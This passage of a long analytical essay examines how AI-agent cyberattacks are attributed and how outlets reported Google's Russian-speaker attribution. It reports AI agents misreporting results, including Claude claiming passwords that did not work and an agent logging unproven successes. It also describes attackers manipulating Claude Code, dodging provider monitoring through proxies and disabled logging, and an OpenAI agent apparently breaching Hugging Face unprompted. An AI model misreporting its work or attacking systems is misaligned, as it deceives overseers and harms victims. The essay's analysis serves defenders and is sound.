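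That loss could be serious, because programmers' habits used to reveal a lot about who had written a piece of code. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), Caliskan-Islam and colleagues collected entries to a Google programming contest and trained software to recognise who had written each one. It picked the right author out of 1,600 about 94% of the time. The test was easier than a real investigation, since the researchers had samples of each contestant's work and knew that the author was one of the 1,600. Even so, the result suggested that an anonymous hacker might be identified if they had also published code under their own name.

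Research on AI-written code has so far focused on which model produced it rather than who used the model. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 32,000 C programs they had collected from eight models. The classifier distinguished two closely related OpenAI models with 97.6% accuracy and picked the right model out of five with 95.4% accuracy. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025), by Tihanyi and colleagues, extended the approach to 20 models, with 88.5% accuracy. Their method still worked after they removed all the comments, so a model's style must also show in the structure of its code.

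These numbers are impressive, but they would be of little help to an investigator here. Knowing which model wrote exploit_agent would only narrow the suspects to that model's users, and a popular model has many millions of them. The researchers also tested whole programs that each came from a single model. A real attack tool could easily combine code from two models, code copied from the internet and a few lines that a person fixed by hand. Neither study tried to identify the native language of the person who prompted the model.

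Knowing the model could help indirectly, because it would tell investigators which company to ask for records, unless the operator ran the model locally.

VMRay, a company that analyses malware, recovered parts of a web console that several people had used to coordinate break-ins. The console marked whether a human or an AI agent had written each entry in its knowledge base. Its interface was mostly in Russian, and users were instructed to write "на русском" ("in Russian"). This is far better evidence of a working language than the exploit_agent comment, because the instruction applied to a whole team. But the console also awarded points for every confirmed exploit, which is normal in a training exercise or hacking contest but strange for a criminal gang. VMRay treats the activity as an intrusion campaign and may well be right, but the language alone can't show whether it was a crime.

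### From a Russian speaker to Russia

Even if the operator speaks Russian, they may not live in Russia. Roughly 250 million people speak the language, while Russia's population is about 145 million. Many Russian speakers live in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and there are sizeable communities in Germany, Israel and the United States.

Many Russian-speaking hackers seem to work from Russia, where they face little risk of extradition, but there are well-known exceptions. In July 2021 an affiliate of REvil, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, attacked customers of the American software company Kaseya and disrupted as many as 1,500 businesses. Police in Poland arrested a Ukrainian man over the attack, and he later pleaded guilty to US charges. Anyone who had inferred from REvil's messages that the attacker was a Russian in Russia would have been wrong about both his nationality and his location.

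The comments don't show which country the operator was in, because a programmer in Almaty and a programmer in Moscow would write the same sentence about API keys. An analyst has to estimate the country from general knowledge of where Russian-speaking hackers live. If 60% of them worked from Russia (again an illustrative number), the 91% chance that exploit_agent's operator speaks Russian would become a 55% chance that a Russian speaker ran the attack from Russia. The more cautious 68% would become 41%. Someone could reasonably accept Google's attribution completely and still think it about as likely as not that the operator was in another country.

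The choice of victims is also weak evidence of who ran the attack. Many Russian-speaking gangs avoid targets in Russia and its neighbours so that local police leave them alone. An attack on French websites fits that habit, but it would also fit hackers from almost any country other than France. Some Russian-speaking criminals do attack Russian targets, such as Silence, which attacked Russian banks before investigators found signs of its activity in more than 25 countries.

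### From Russia to the Russian state

The last step, deciding whether Russian criminals or Russian intelligence officers ran the attack, is the one with political consequences. The comments are almost useless for it because both groups write notes in Russian. If both are equally likely to leave such comments, finding them doesn't favour either.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the Russian-speaking suspects are criminals and 20% work for the state, and that half of each group would leave Russian comments on a server like this one. Finding the comments would then leave the odds at 80 to 20. If intelligence officers are more careful than criminals, and only 40% of them would leave such comments, the chance that the operator is a criminal rises from 80% to about 83%. The Russian text is therefore only very slight evidence that the operator is a Russian-speaking criminal rather than a Russian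 spy.

For someone who starts with no idea who ran the attack, the Russian-language comments make every Russian-speaking suspect more likely, including the Russian state's hackers, and make English-speaking teenagers and Chinese contractors less likely. But the comments are at least as strong evidence for Russian-speaking criminals as for state hackers, and there were probably more criminals to start with.

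The line between criminals and the state isn't always clear in Russia. The access seller in CloudSEK's investigation spent most of the recorded period on ordinary commercial crime, such as stealing passwords and decrypting the backups of companies' firewalls. Late in the timeline, the seller set up new infrastructure to control hacked machines and began collecting material from Ukrainian defence and aerospace organisations, including their private source code. An intelligence service may have hired or pressured the seller, but the seller may also have found a new customer or acted out of patriotism. Because the seller spoke Russian throughout, the suspicion of state involvement comes from the change in victims and in the type of data stolen.

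Even when investigators know who did something, they can struggle to show who ordered it. In 2021 someone leaked the email addresses of people who had registered to support Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned Russian opposition leader, and used the list to send them threats. Before that year's parliamentary election, a second campaign used the same list to send fake voting recommendations. The motive was fairly clear, because Navalny was the Kremlin's most prominent opponent. Malfors' *Identifying Yutek-NN Personnel Linked to Past Cyber Campaigns Serving Russian State Interests* (2026) names the person who controlled the accounts and servers behind the emails. It establishes where he worked and that he probably reported to a former FSB officer.

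Malfors had a man's name, his employer, a boss with an intelligence background and an obviously political target, but expressed only low confidence that he and a colleague had acted on someone's instructions to serve interests associated with the FSB and the presidential administration. An instruction about API keys can't support even that much confidence about who gave the orders.

Firms do attribute AI-assisted attacks to Russian state groups when they have more evidence. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) covers a report from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, about a group that used Claude to spy on Ukrainian government agencies and military drone makers. Anthropic wrote that its identification of the group was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. The victims alone make a Russian government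 interest easy to believe. The French websites on the exploit_agent server give no comparable hint.

### Evidence that would strengthen the link

The best new evidence would be independent of the comments, so that a single forgery or copied file couldn't explain both. Even a fairly weak clue of this kind would help. For example, a clue that was three times as likely to turn up if the operator spoke Russian as if they didn't would raise the cautious estimate of 68% to about 87%.

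**Transcripts and prompts.** The software that runs AI agents may save their conversations with the operator. The open server in CloudSEK's cryptocurrency case contained transcripts of the agents' sessions and a history of the commands that the operator had typed. Records like these could contain thousands of words that a person wrote quickly, without expecting anyone else to read them, possibly including a few lines typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language. exploit_agent's agents must have had instructions too. If those were in Russian, the comments would look much less like leftovers from somebody else's project. The news accounts don't mention what language the instructions were in.

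The company that rented out the staging server may have account records with a customer's name, email address and recovery phone number, as may the companies that issued the API keys. Any one record may be false or lead only to another victim, but people sometimes make mistakes. Malfors identified the man behind the Navalny emails mainly by his control of accounts and servers, and didn't need to rely on the language of the messages.

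Hackers often pay for servers in cryptocurrency, and most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transaction. If investigators can trace a payment to an exchange that checks its customers' identities, they may be able to get the customer's name with a court order. Payments are also one of the few kinds of evidence that could reveal a sponsor, since a salary or other regular transfer may be traceable to whoever sent it.

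People tend to work during the day, so the times at which an attacker logs in can suggest a time zone. This method isn't very precise, because Moscow shares its time with Minsk, Istanbul and Nairobi, and Russia has 11 time zones. It's even weaker with exploit_agent, because AI agents work around the clock and the timing of their attacks would mostly reflect when software makers published patches. Investigators would have to pick out what a human did, such as editing the configuration file or restarting the system after a crash. A gap in that activity during the first week of January, when Russia takes a long public holiday, would be more informative than the daily pattern.

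**Reused servers and tools.** If the operator had used the same server, encryption key or unusual script in an earlier attack, investigators could draw on evidence from that case. This is how analysts usually link an anonymous cluster of activity to a known group. A server's location is a much weaker clue than its history, because anyone can rent one almost anywhere. The machine that attackers used against the Thai finance ministry was in Hong Kong, but that alone does not show where they were based.

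Most of this would identify a person or a group but might not show whether a government directed the attack. To show that, investigators would need something like messages assigning the targets, money from an agency or a front company, or stolen data in a government's possession.

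## The China-linked group and the users of open-source attack tools

The China-linked group in the November report was still building its attack framework, which Markovic says was "likely for espionage", while exploit_agent's operator had already stolen data. The published accounts don't connect the two, and Otto lists them separately.

Otto and Markovic don't give the group a name or a UNC number, and they don't report whom it had attacked, how far it had got with the framework or why Google links it to China.

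Google probably used the word "espionage" because of the group's record, since an unfinished framework may not have stolen anything yet. Its analysts may already have been tracking these people as spies when they found them working on a new tool. If so, the link to China rests on a history of activity and is probably stronger than the link between exploit_agent and Russian speakers, which rests on comments in a file. But outsiders have less evidence for checking the link to China, because reporters have at least quoted one of the Russian comments.

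### Google's earlier findings about China

In its September 2026 issue, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a China-linked espionage group had tried to use Gemini to design an automated penetration-testing framework, according to SecurityBrief US. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The group wanted software that could observe a target's systems, reason about what to do next and explore by itself. Google would have had a good idea of this from the prompts, which had to describe the software.

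Cybersecurity Dive, summarising the same issue, describes a China-nexus espionage group that has targeted government bodies in the past and had recently built an AI-assisted framework for breaking into systems and for the work that follows a break-in. This may be the same group that used Gemini, and it may also be the group in the November report. If all three are the same, we know the group's usual targets and one source of Google's evidence. But a group that had already built a framework by September wouldn't need to be building one in November, unless it was working on a new version, and several Chinese groups could easily have had the same idea.

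The September issue also described hackers installing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, inside cloud systems they had already broken into, so that the model ran on the victim's own computers. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, GTIG suspects UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group that has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Earlier investigations found that the group had kept access to some research networks for more than a year.

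Google judges that UNC6508 has links to China, but it only suspects that the group was responsible for these intrusions. Either judgement could be wrong even if the other is right.

Morris notes in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that running a model this way lets hackers avoid commercial services that could monitor them. But because the model is on the victim's machines, an incident response team might recover the instructions that the hackers gave it. Morris also reports that China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations. The denial is weak evidence, because the embassy would presumably have rejected them even if they were true.

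In May, the suspected China-linked actor that attacked a Japanese technology firm had relied on two frameworks available to others, Hexstrike and Strix, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. The actor also targeted a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. It paired Hexstrike with a memory system called Graphiti, which recorded what the agent had found about the target, and the agent switched between scanning programs on its own. Read in order, the three issues suggest that Chinese groups went from borrowing frameworks to writing their own within about six months, though different groups may have been doing both all along.

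APT27, a long-tracked Chinese group, used Gemini for the more mundane task of writing a program to manage a fleet of devices. The code fixed the number of relays that traffic would pass through at three. An ordinary VPN usually has one, so GTIG concluded that the program probably belonged to an anonymisation network. The program also listed routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices as supported hardware. Traffic relayed through such devices appears to come from ordinary home connections, so if APT27 finishes this network, the internet addresses in its future attacks will be less useful as evidence.

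Cybersecurity Dive reports that by September, John Hultquist of GTIG thought it safe to assume that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". Evidence that an attacker used AI therefore doesn't narrow down the suspects, though evidence of a particular AI tool might if few people had it.

### CAIRN, PentAGI and ARTEX

Several of the hackers in the November report used open-source pentesting frameworks, whose developers publish the code for security testers but which anyone can get. OODA Loop's *PentAGI* describes how the framework of that name works. The user gives a goal to a coordinating agent, which directs three specialist agents, including a researcher that gathers information and looks up known vulnerabilities. The framework divides the job into tasks, subtasks and single actions, and needs very little human direction. VXControl publishes PentAGI as a testing tool, but a program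 can't easily check whether its user has the owner's permission to attack a system.

Otto reports that Google observed CAIRN and PentAGI in activity against an aerospace organisation in the United States and organisations across Asia. His account doesn't attribute the use of either tool to anyone or say which targets each was used against. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, is about the aerospace case. The summary under it is about Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI, but neither the headline nor the summary attributes the aerospace intrusion to anyone.

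Unit 42 also attributed some CAIRN attacks in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), published four days before Google's report. Mirko Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, describes these attackers as Chinese-speaking and reports that they gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets.

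The same people may have attacked the aerospace organisation, and the two reports may even describe the same campaign. The main evidence is the shared tool, CAIRN, but anybody can download it. Aerospace is also close to defence, and the reports appeared in the same week.

The label "Chinese-speaking" doesn't mean these attackers are in China, because people also speak Chinese in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. Their targets are a better hint of a government's involvement than the French websites on the exploit_agent server, because information about activists and weapons makers is more useful to a state than to a thief.

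ARTEX has drawn more attention than any of the other frameworks. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their own security, according to Faisal (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports*. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

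Google and Mandiant had already covered ARTEX in a separate report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October. Aurora Blum and David Mainor helped write it and also worked on the November report. *ARTEX and Friends* advises defenders on intrusions that run at machine speed, and it describes ARTEX and similar frameworks as tools that various "threat actors" use, not as one group's signature.

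Others have tied particular ARTEX attacks to China. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) covers findings by the security firms CrowdStrike and Kaspersky about Chinese-linked hackers who used ARTEX and a similar platform, CyberStrikeAI. On 4 December, The New York Times reported that US officials suspected that hackers tied to China had used ARTEX to breach several government agencies, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

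The officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). They thought it only likely that the attackers had used ARTEX on the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database of criminal records. The officials may have evidence that security firms lack, such as intercepted messages, so their confidence about China could have a much better basis than the choice of tool, though newspaper readers can't tell whether it does.

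### Why a shared tool is weak evidence of who used it

Many of the public attributions involving these frameworks point to China or to Chinese speakers, so the use of ARTEX or CAIRN is weak evidence of a Chinese link. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who describes China's hackers as "often some of the first" to use new tools. People who follow Chinese security projects presumably also heard of ARTEX earlier than most.

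The effect is probably small, though, and it fades as other hackers adopt the tool. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40 of the 100 hackers who might have attacked a company have links to China. If 20% of those 40 and 10% of the other 60 use ARTEX, eight of its 14 users have links to China. Finding ARTEX on the company's network would then raise the chance of a China-linked attacker from 40% to 57%. Once 20% of the other hackers use it too, the chance is 40% whether or not investigators find ARTEX. The FBI's warning and the press coverage may have hastened this, because criminals who follow the news could learn from them which tool to try. Markovic reports that financially motivated groups are already experimenting with these frameworks.

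A shared tool is even less useful for picking out a single group. When only one group has a piece of malware, finding it in two places is a good reason to connect them. But every ARTEX user starts with the same code. The conspicuous traces that such frameworks leave will help a company detect ARTEX but won't help it much to identify who is running it, because another user's attack would leave the same traces.

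Sorting attacks by tool can be misleading. For example, attackers used Hermes Agent, an open-source framework for running AI agents, against Thailand's finance ministry. A hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai used it to search for vulnerable servers, and whoever attacked Taiwan's government in 2026 built part of their system from it. The shared tool alone is no reason to attribute all three to one group.

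The nationality of a tool's author is also a poor guide to who is using it. In its May issue, GTIG described hackers testing a plugin that gives a model a library of more than 85,000 vulnerabilities, which the Chinese bug-reporting platform WooYun had collected between 2010 and 2016. The material is in Chinese, but the plugin is on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and a language model can interpret the material for someone who doesn't read Chinese. GTIG discussed the plugin in a passage about groups linked to both China and North Korea.

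Shared tools also make it easy to disguise where an attack comes from. A hacker could look Chinese just by running ARTEX, which they might have wanted to use anyway, while looking Russian requires planting Russian text and hoping that it's convincing. Hackers who use ARTEX could also look Chinese without meaning to.

### What remains when an AI model chooses the steps

Most groups' habits weren't distinctive enough to identify them even when people made all the decisions, and AI agents will probably make groups harder to tell apart. Two groups that give the same goal to the same model in the same framework may well carry out very similar attacks, and a group that switches models may be mistaken for two different groups.

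Morris reports that hackers can now complete some campaigns in under six hours. This speed also reduces the evidence available to investigators, because an operator who types one instruction and returns hours later leaves very few timestamps from which to guess a time zone.

The hacker in Zhuhai, who goes by the names knaithe and KnYuan, is the most instructive public case because Unit 42 obtained records of the agent's reasoning. The hacker ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through Hermes Agent and sent the agent orders over Telegram. While carrying out one order, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory when it should have used an isolated folder. This exposed the whole workspace, including keys, target lists, attack scripts, command history and logs of the agent's sessions.

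In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent first looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 and tried to break in, but failed. It then surveyed ten families of products and settled on n8n, a program for automating routine office work. It was impressed by the severity score of a flaw in n8n, and also by the 258 stars that GitHub users had given to a published exploit. (Stars are roughly the site's version of "likes".)

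Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator after the initial task, so the model seems to have chosen to focus on n8n, based largely on what was popular on GitHub that spring. An analyst who saw only the resulting attacks might have attributed that focus to the hacker, who may not have cared about n8n at all.

Working by hand, knaithe stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The operator also kept returning to a government body in Malaysia for several days, adjusting the attack and later hiding behind a proxy. Unit 42 concluded that this showed stronger intent than the automated attacks, which had targeted systems in China indiscriminately. That seems right, and in other cases too, the attacks a hacker carries out by hand are probably better evidence of what they want than the attacks they automate.

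Defenders can also mistake an agent's errors for human persistence. In *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, the security firm Hunt.io describes how one of the operator's agents recorded an attack as successful without evidence that it had worked. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the operator's system kept assigning work based on the original claim. A defender who saw only the repeated attempts might have thought a human attacker had a special interest in the target.

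Some evidence still remains, mostly from the work a person has to do, such as setting the goal, opening the accounts, renting the server and deciding what to do with the stolen data. Many users also modify their tools, as knaithe did by adding two home-made sets of instructions to Hermes Agent, one for attacking a certain kind of web service and one for searching a database of internet-connected machines. If the same instructions turned up on a second server, they would link the two servers much more strongly than Hermes Agent itself would.

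The companies that run the models may have records too. knaithe reached Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools through a third-party proxy, which made the activity harder to trace, and turned off some record-keeping in OpenAI's. These steps didn't fully hide the activity. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had already disabled an account it believes belonged to this campaign.

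### The case for an operator in Zhuhai

Unit 42 states without qualification that knaithe is in Zhuhai, citing the operator's activity on GitHub, particularly the upkeep of 1DayNews. This program collects announcements of new flaws from 17 sources, uses DeepSeek to identify those that look exploitable, and sends alerts over Telegram. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* also gives GitHub as the basis for Unit 42's description of knaithe as "an opportunistic exploit operator".

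The program and the attacks involve the same model and messaging service, and both depend on recently announced flaws, which is pretty good evidence that the GitHub user and the attacker are the same person. It's less clear how Unit 42 linked that person to a city. GitHub users can put any location on their profiles, and a program that collects security news could come from anywhere. Unit 42's attribution section gives no confidence level, but moderate confidence seems about right.

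Unit 42 identified an alias, knaithe, and a city, but no sponsor. It doesn't connect knaithe to the Chinese state, and the evidence gives it little reason to. The automated attacks were on systems inside China, which would be unusual targets for a Chinese spy.

AI did a lot of the work in this case but caused none of the confirmed damage. Every autonomous attempt in the recovered logs failed, and the data thefts were all manual. A sceptic could fairly question the name "autonomous hacking campaign". Unit 42 concedes that the campaign had limited impact, but says the agent narrowly failed because of how its targets happened to be set up and would have got into systems with weaker settings. The logs support that. There may also be uncounted victims, because the operator had deleted a file listing the targets of another batch of attacks.

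### Anthropic and GTG-1002

Anthropic made a bolder attribution in November 2025. In September, it had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the tool into attacking roughly 30 targets worldwide, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and said it had high confidence in the attribution. The targets were in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and the group broke into a small number of them.

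AI Era's *GTG-1002* quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. Human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. So GTG-1002 doesn't contradict Google's claim to have found the first attack with no human involved, although it came fairly close to running without humans a year earlier.

Google's evidence came from a server that the attacker had left open, while Anthropic ran the model that the attacker was using and could read the requests. That put Anthropic in about the best possible position to judge how much of the work the AI did, but a less obviously good one to identify a government. Account records and prompts can show what a user asked for and perhaps where they connected from, but they seldom show who the user works for. Anthropic may have had more evidence than this, but it published little of the reasoning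 behind the link to the Chinese state.

Security researchers objected to the report almost at once. Some complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, so other firms couldn't look for the group in their own records. Others told the technology site Ars Technica that they doubted the figure for autonomy, because the models they used were far less capable and compliant. Anthropic had itself reported that Claude exaggerated its results during the campaign and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

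Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This partly answers the first complaint, since the people who most needed the details could get them privately, but it doesn't help anyone else check the attribution.

Two cases in 2026 weakened the doubts about autonomy. In the summer, as Otto mentions, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by November Google had found exploit_agent. The 80–90% figure is no longer hard to believe. But neither case shows whether the Chinese state was behind GTG-1002, and the public evidence on that question is as thin as it was in 2025.

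### The attacks on Taiwan

The attacks on Taiwan in 2026 were more ambitious than knaithe's. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes how the operator combined Hermes Agent with OpenClaw, another open-source project, and added software that weighed probabilities to choose its next step and could direct up to eight agents at once. From their first foothold, the attackers reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, government IT suppliers and a government email system.

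The cybersecurity company Dream Security investigated the campaign. Its chief strategy officer, Amir Becker, said nobody had previously used this degree of autonomy against a government. He was ranking the campaign against earlier ones, not measuring its autonomy, so his claim can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 80–90% figure. Dream sells security to governments and so has some interest in making the attack sound frightening, although the number of organisations the attackers reached suggests that the system worked quite well.

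Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August but didn't publicly attribute it to a specific state. China is the obvious suspect, but the reasoning rests on motive. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a government preparing for a possible conflict would want to understand the systems of the island's energy companies. An ordinary thief would have less use for access to a nuclear safety agency. The same reasoning would point to China after almost any serious attack on Taiwan's infrastructure, including one by somebody else. The operator's two main tools add little evidence of who was responsible, because anyone can download them for free.

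The ministry's silence is weak evidence. Taiwanese officials may have lacked technical proof or been waiting for an investigation to finish. They probably weren't being polite, since they accuse China of cyberattacks fairly often.

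## How Politico and other outlets reported the attribution

Outlets in at least five countries took the exploit_agent story from one article, which Politico's European edition published on 16 November, the same day as Google's report. The link several of them give includes the words "google says russian speakers behind first ever fully automated ai cyberattack", so the headline was probably the same or very similar. If so, the headline described the attribution fairly, since it named a language rather than a country.

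The outlets that cite the article give a reasonable idea of the rest. The Jerusalem Post quotes two passages. In one, Politico wrote that AI models had often needed skilled hackers to guide them or fix their mistakes. In the other, it wrote that the attack "could mark an inflection point in the use of AI for cyberattacks". Romanian and Ukrainian summaries agree on the background Politico gave, including recent flaws in PHP and a series of cyberattacks on supermarket refrigeration in Europe, some of which had been linked to Iran.

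The summaries differ on where the Russian text appeared. *Politico* (2026), a short item in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, cites the outlet Politico as reporting that the hackers used Russian in a configuration file to set up keys. Texty's Ukrainian summary, *Російськомовні хакери здійснили першу повністю автоматизовану ШІ-кібератаку* (2026), and the Romanian summaries refer instead to the hackers' "technical documentation". Both descriptions probably come from the same comments, since none of the outlets that mention documentation describes a manual.

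None of these outlets names anyone Politico interviewed, and the quotations they repeat about the attack come from Google. They also don't mention the China-linked group. They are unlikely to have all dropped it independently, so Politico probably left it out.

### How Politico's story spread

The Romanian news agency News.ro was among the early outlets to report the attribution. Judging by the wording of its link, its headline was the same one that a Romanian business site used the next day for Income Magazine's *Google* (2026). It translates roughly as "Google: Russian-speaking hackers said to have carried out first fully automated cyberattack". The Romanian verb form indicates that the writer is reporting a claim without vouching for it.

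By contrast, *Primul atac cibernetic realizat complet automatizat cu ajutorul AI, raportat de Google* (Ilie, 2026), a story for the Romanian site HotNews.ro, had a headline whose second half means "Suspicions point towards Russia". HotNews published it at 20:31 on 16 November. Less than an hour later, the Moldovan broadcaster PRO TV Chișinău (2026) ran a story under the same headline, crediting both News.ro and HotNews.

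PRO TV and Income Magazine published nearly identical texts, so the difference between "Russian-speaking hackers" and "suspicions point towards Russia" came only from the headline writers. Both texts explain that Google had found Russian in the documentation but had not established that the hackers were acting on orders from Moscow. This is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the hackers were Russians and only their orders were in doubt, when Google had not established that they were in Russia either.

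The longest summary of Politico's article is *Politico* (2026), published early on 17 November by NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language news site in Israel. It is the only one to name exploit_agent or describe the exposed server, the stolen data and the conspicuous traces that such tools leave. NEWSru.co.il may have had more of the article to work with, but it may also have consulted Google's report or another news story and credited everything to Politico. It also states plainly that Google had not tied the hackers to any group or state, but it doesn't separate its sources clearly enough to tell whether Politico wrote that too.

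Kommersant published its item that evening under the headline "Politico: Russian-speaking hackers accused in automated AI cyberattack", which makes it sound as though Politico had made the accusation. The text starts with Google and links to its report. It doesn't mention that Google named no state, which many readers of a Russian newspaper would presumably want to know.

Another Russian outlet, the online newspaper Vek (2026), covers the AI agents and the French websites in its headline and opening sentence but doesn't mention Russian speakers or the Russian language there. Newsweek made the same choice, so the omission may not be political.

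### Outlets that worked from Google's report

Otto wrote his story for CyberScoop, an American cybersecurity news site. It appeared more than four hours after Ilie's, which may partly explain why European outlets relied on Politico. Otto wrote in his second paragraph that Google had not named a group or state, and in his third he explained the basis for the attribution. Someone who read only that far would have had a fairly accurate idea of what Google had and hadn't found.

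Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, interviewed Kelli Vanderlee of GTIG for its 19 November article. It also reproduced Google's image of the Russian comments, so readers could see some of the evidence.

Stevenson (2026) wrote *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* for Human Events, a conservative American outlet. He quotes Google's executive summary at some length but doesn't mention the Russian comments.

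The Lithuanian news site 15min credits Google's team in the opening sentence of *Prancūzija tapo dirbtinio intelekto pagrindu vykdomos programišių atakos taikiniu* (2026). The full headline states that France has become the target of an AI-based hacking attack and that the attackers used "Russian-language code".

The table compares eleven outlets. Where a headline and the text below it differ, it gives both.

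| Outlet | Country | November 2026 | Name for the attackers | Evidence given for the Russian link | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO TV Chișinău | Moldova | 16 | Headline: suspicions point towards Russia. Text: Russian-speaking hackers | Russian in technical documentation | Not mentioned |
| Otto, CyberScoop | US | 16 | Russian-speaking hackers, no group or state named | Comments in the code, including a configuration file | A separate group |
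| NEWSru.co.il | Israel | 17 | Russian-speaking hackers, no group or state named | Comments and instructions in configuration files | Not mentioned |
| Texty | Ukraine | 17 | Russian-speaking hackers | Language of technical documentation | Not mentioned |
| Kommersant | Russia | 17 | Russian-speaking hackers | Configuration file | Not mentioned |
| Geekweek | Poland | 17 | Headline: an agent that struck from Russia. Text: suspected Russian-speaking operator | "Russian-language software" | Page title: joined with Russia. Text: separate groups |
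| Matthews, Newsweek | US | 17 | Hackers, criminals | None | Not mentioned |
| Stevenson, Human Events | US | 17 | Headline: Russian AI bots. Text: Russian actors | None | Not mentioned |
| 15min | Lithuania | By 18 | Hackers using instructions in Russian | Russian-language code and instructions | Not in the headline or opening |
| Information Age | Australia | 19 | Possibly a Russian-speaking threat actor | Comments in a copy of exploit_agent on one server | Not in its account of exploit_agent |
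| The Jerusalem Post | Israel | 19 | Russian-speaking hackers | None | Not mentioned |

These outlets aren't a random sample, so the table can't show how common each wording was in the press worldwide. It does suggest that working from Google's original report didn't guarantee accuracy. Stevenson and Geekweek both had details from it but still went further than Google did, while NEWSru.co.il and Texty credited Politico and kept to "Russian-speaking".

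### From "may have" to "Russian-speaking hackers"

Information Age reported that a Russian speaker "may have" been involved. Most of the other outlets, including careful ones, referred to Russian-speaking hackers without that qualification. If Information Age's paraphrase is accurate, most readers saw a tentative inference presented as fact.

Some outlets kept some of the uncertainty about the attribution. Geekweek calls the operator "suspected" in its text, and NEWSru.co.il writes that the comments were the reason to suppose that the hackers spoke Russian. Otto states the attribution more firmly in his opening sentence but gives the evidence soon afterwards. The Jerusalem Post neither hedges the claim nor explains where it came from.

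Several outlets also reported as fact that the Russian speakers had made the tool, exploit_agent. The Jerusalem Post wrote that they developed it, as did PRO TV and Income Magazine in a shared Romanian text, and Texty wrote that they created it. Outlets that say the hackers both built exploit_agent and attacked France with it rule out, without any new evidence, the possibility that the developer and the attacker were different people.

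Some of the same outlets were more careful about whether this was the first such attack. PRO TV wrote that it "could be" the first and Texty that it was "probably" the first, but NEWSru.co.il and Kommersant called it the first in history, though Kommersant specified that it was the first *targeted* attack of this kind. That qualification is useful because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, apparently without anyone directing them to attack it.

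### From "Russian-speaking" to "Russian"

Google accused nobody in particular, but a reader of Stevenson's story would naturally conclude that it had accused the Kremlin, or at least hackers working for it. The story refers to "Russian actors", and the picture above it combines Google with Vladimir Putin. "Russian" can describe a language, a nationality or a government, and readers of a story about hacking will often think of the government.

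"Russian AI bots" is also a doubtful description of the AI. exploit_agent used several language models, including some from outside companies, and none of the accounts identifies any of the models as Russian. Google's evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that a Russian speaker set up or wrote the software that directed the models.

Stevenson also writes that Google "identified the hackers on Monday". Google wrote that it had identified threat actors *using* AI tools in a new way, a sentence Otto quotes in part. This means Google had noticed the activity, not that it knew who was responsible. Stevenson may have shortened the sentence without realizing that this changed its meaning.

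Geekweek wrote in its headline that the AI agent struck "from Russia". The reported evidence doesn't support this, because comments in Russian don't show where the operator was.

The wording in HotNews and PRO TV, "suspicions point towards Russia", is vaguer and harder to call false because it doesn't specify who has the suspicions. Many people probably suspected Russia when they heard about the comments, but the first half of the headline names Google, so readers would assume the suspicions were Google's.

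15min's headline identified the hackers only by their language, but the outlet filed the story under the keyword "Russian sabotage". The Jerusalem Post tagged its story "Ukraine", though the text doesn't mention Ukraine. Editors choose such labels partly to help readers and search engines find related stories, and may not have meant them as claims about this attack. But a reader who clicked on "Russian sabotage" would expect stories about things Russia had done, and would find this one among them.

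Vocabulary doesn't explain the change, since Polish has a separate word for "Russian-speaking" and Geekweek uses it in the text. Russian and Ukrainian also have different words for people who speak Russian and for people or things from Russia, and Kommersant, NEWSru.co.il and Texty all chose the word for speakers. The distinction may come more naturally to their readers, many of whom speak Russian without being Russian citizens or know people who do.

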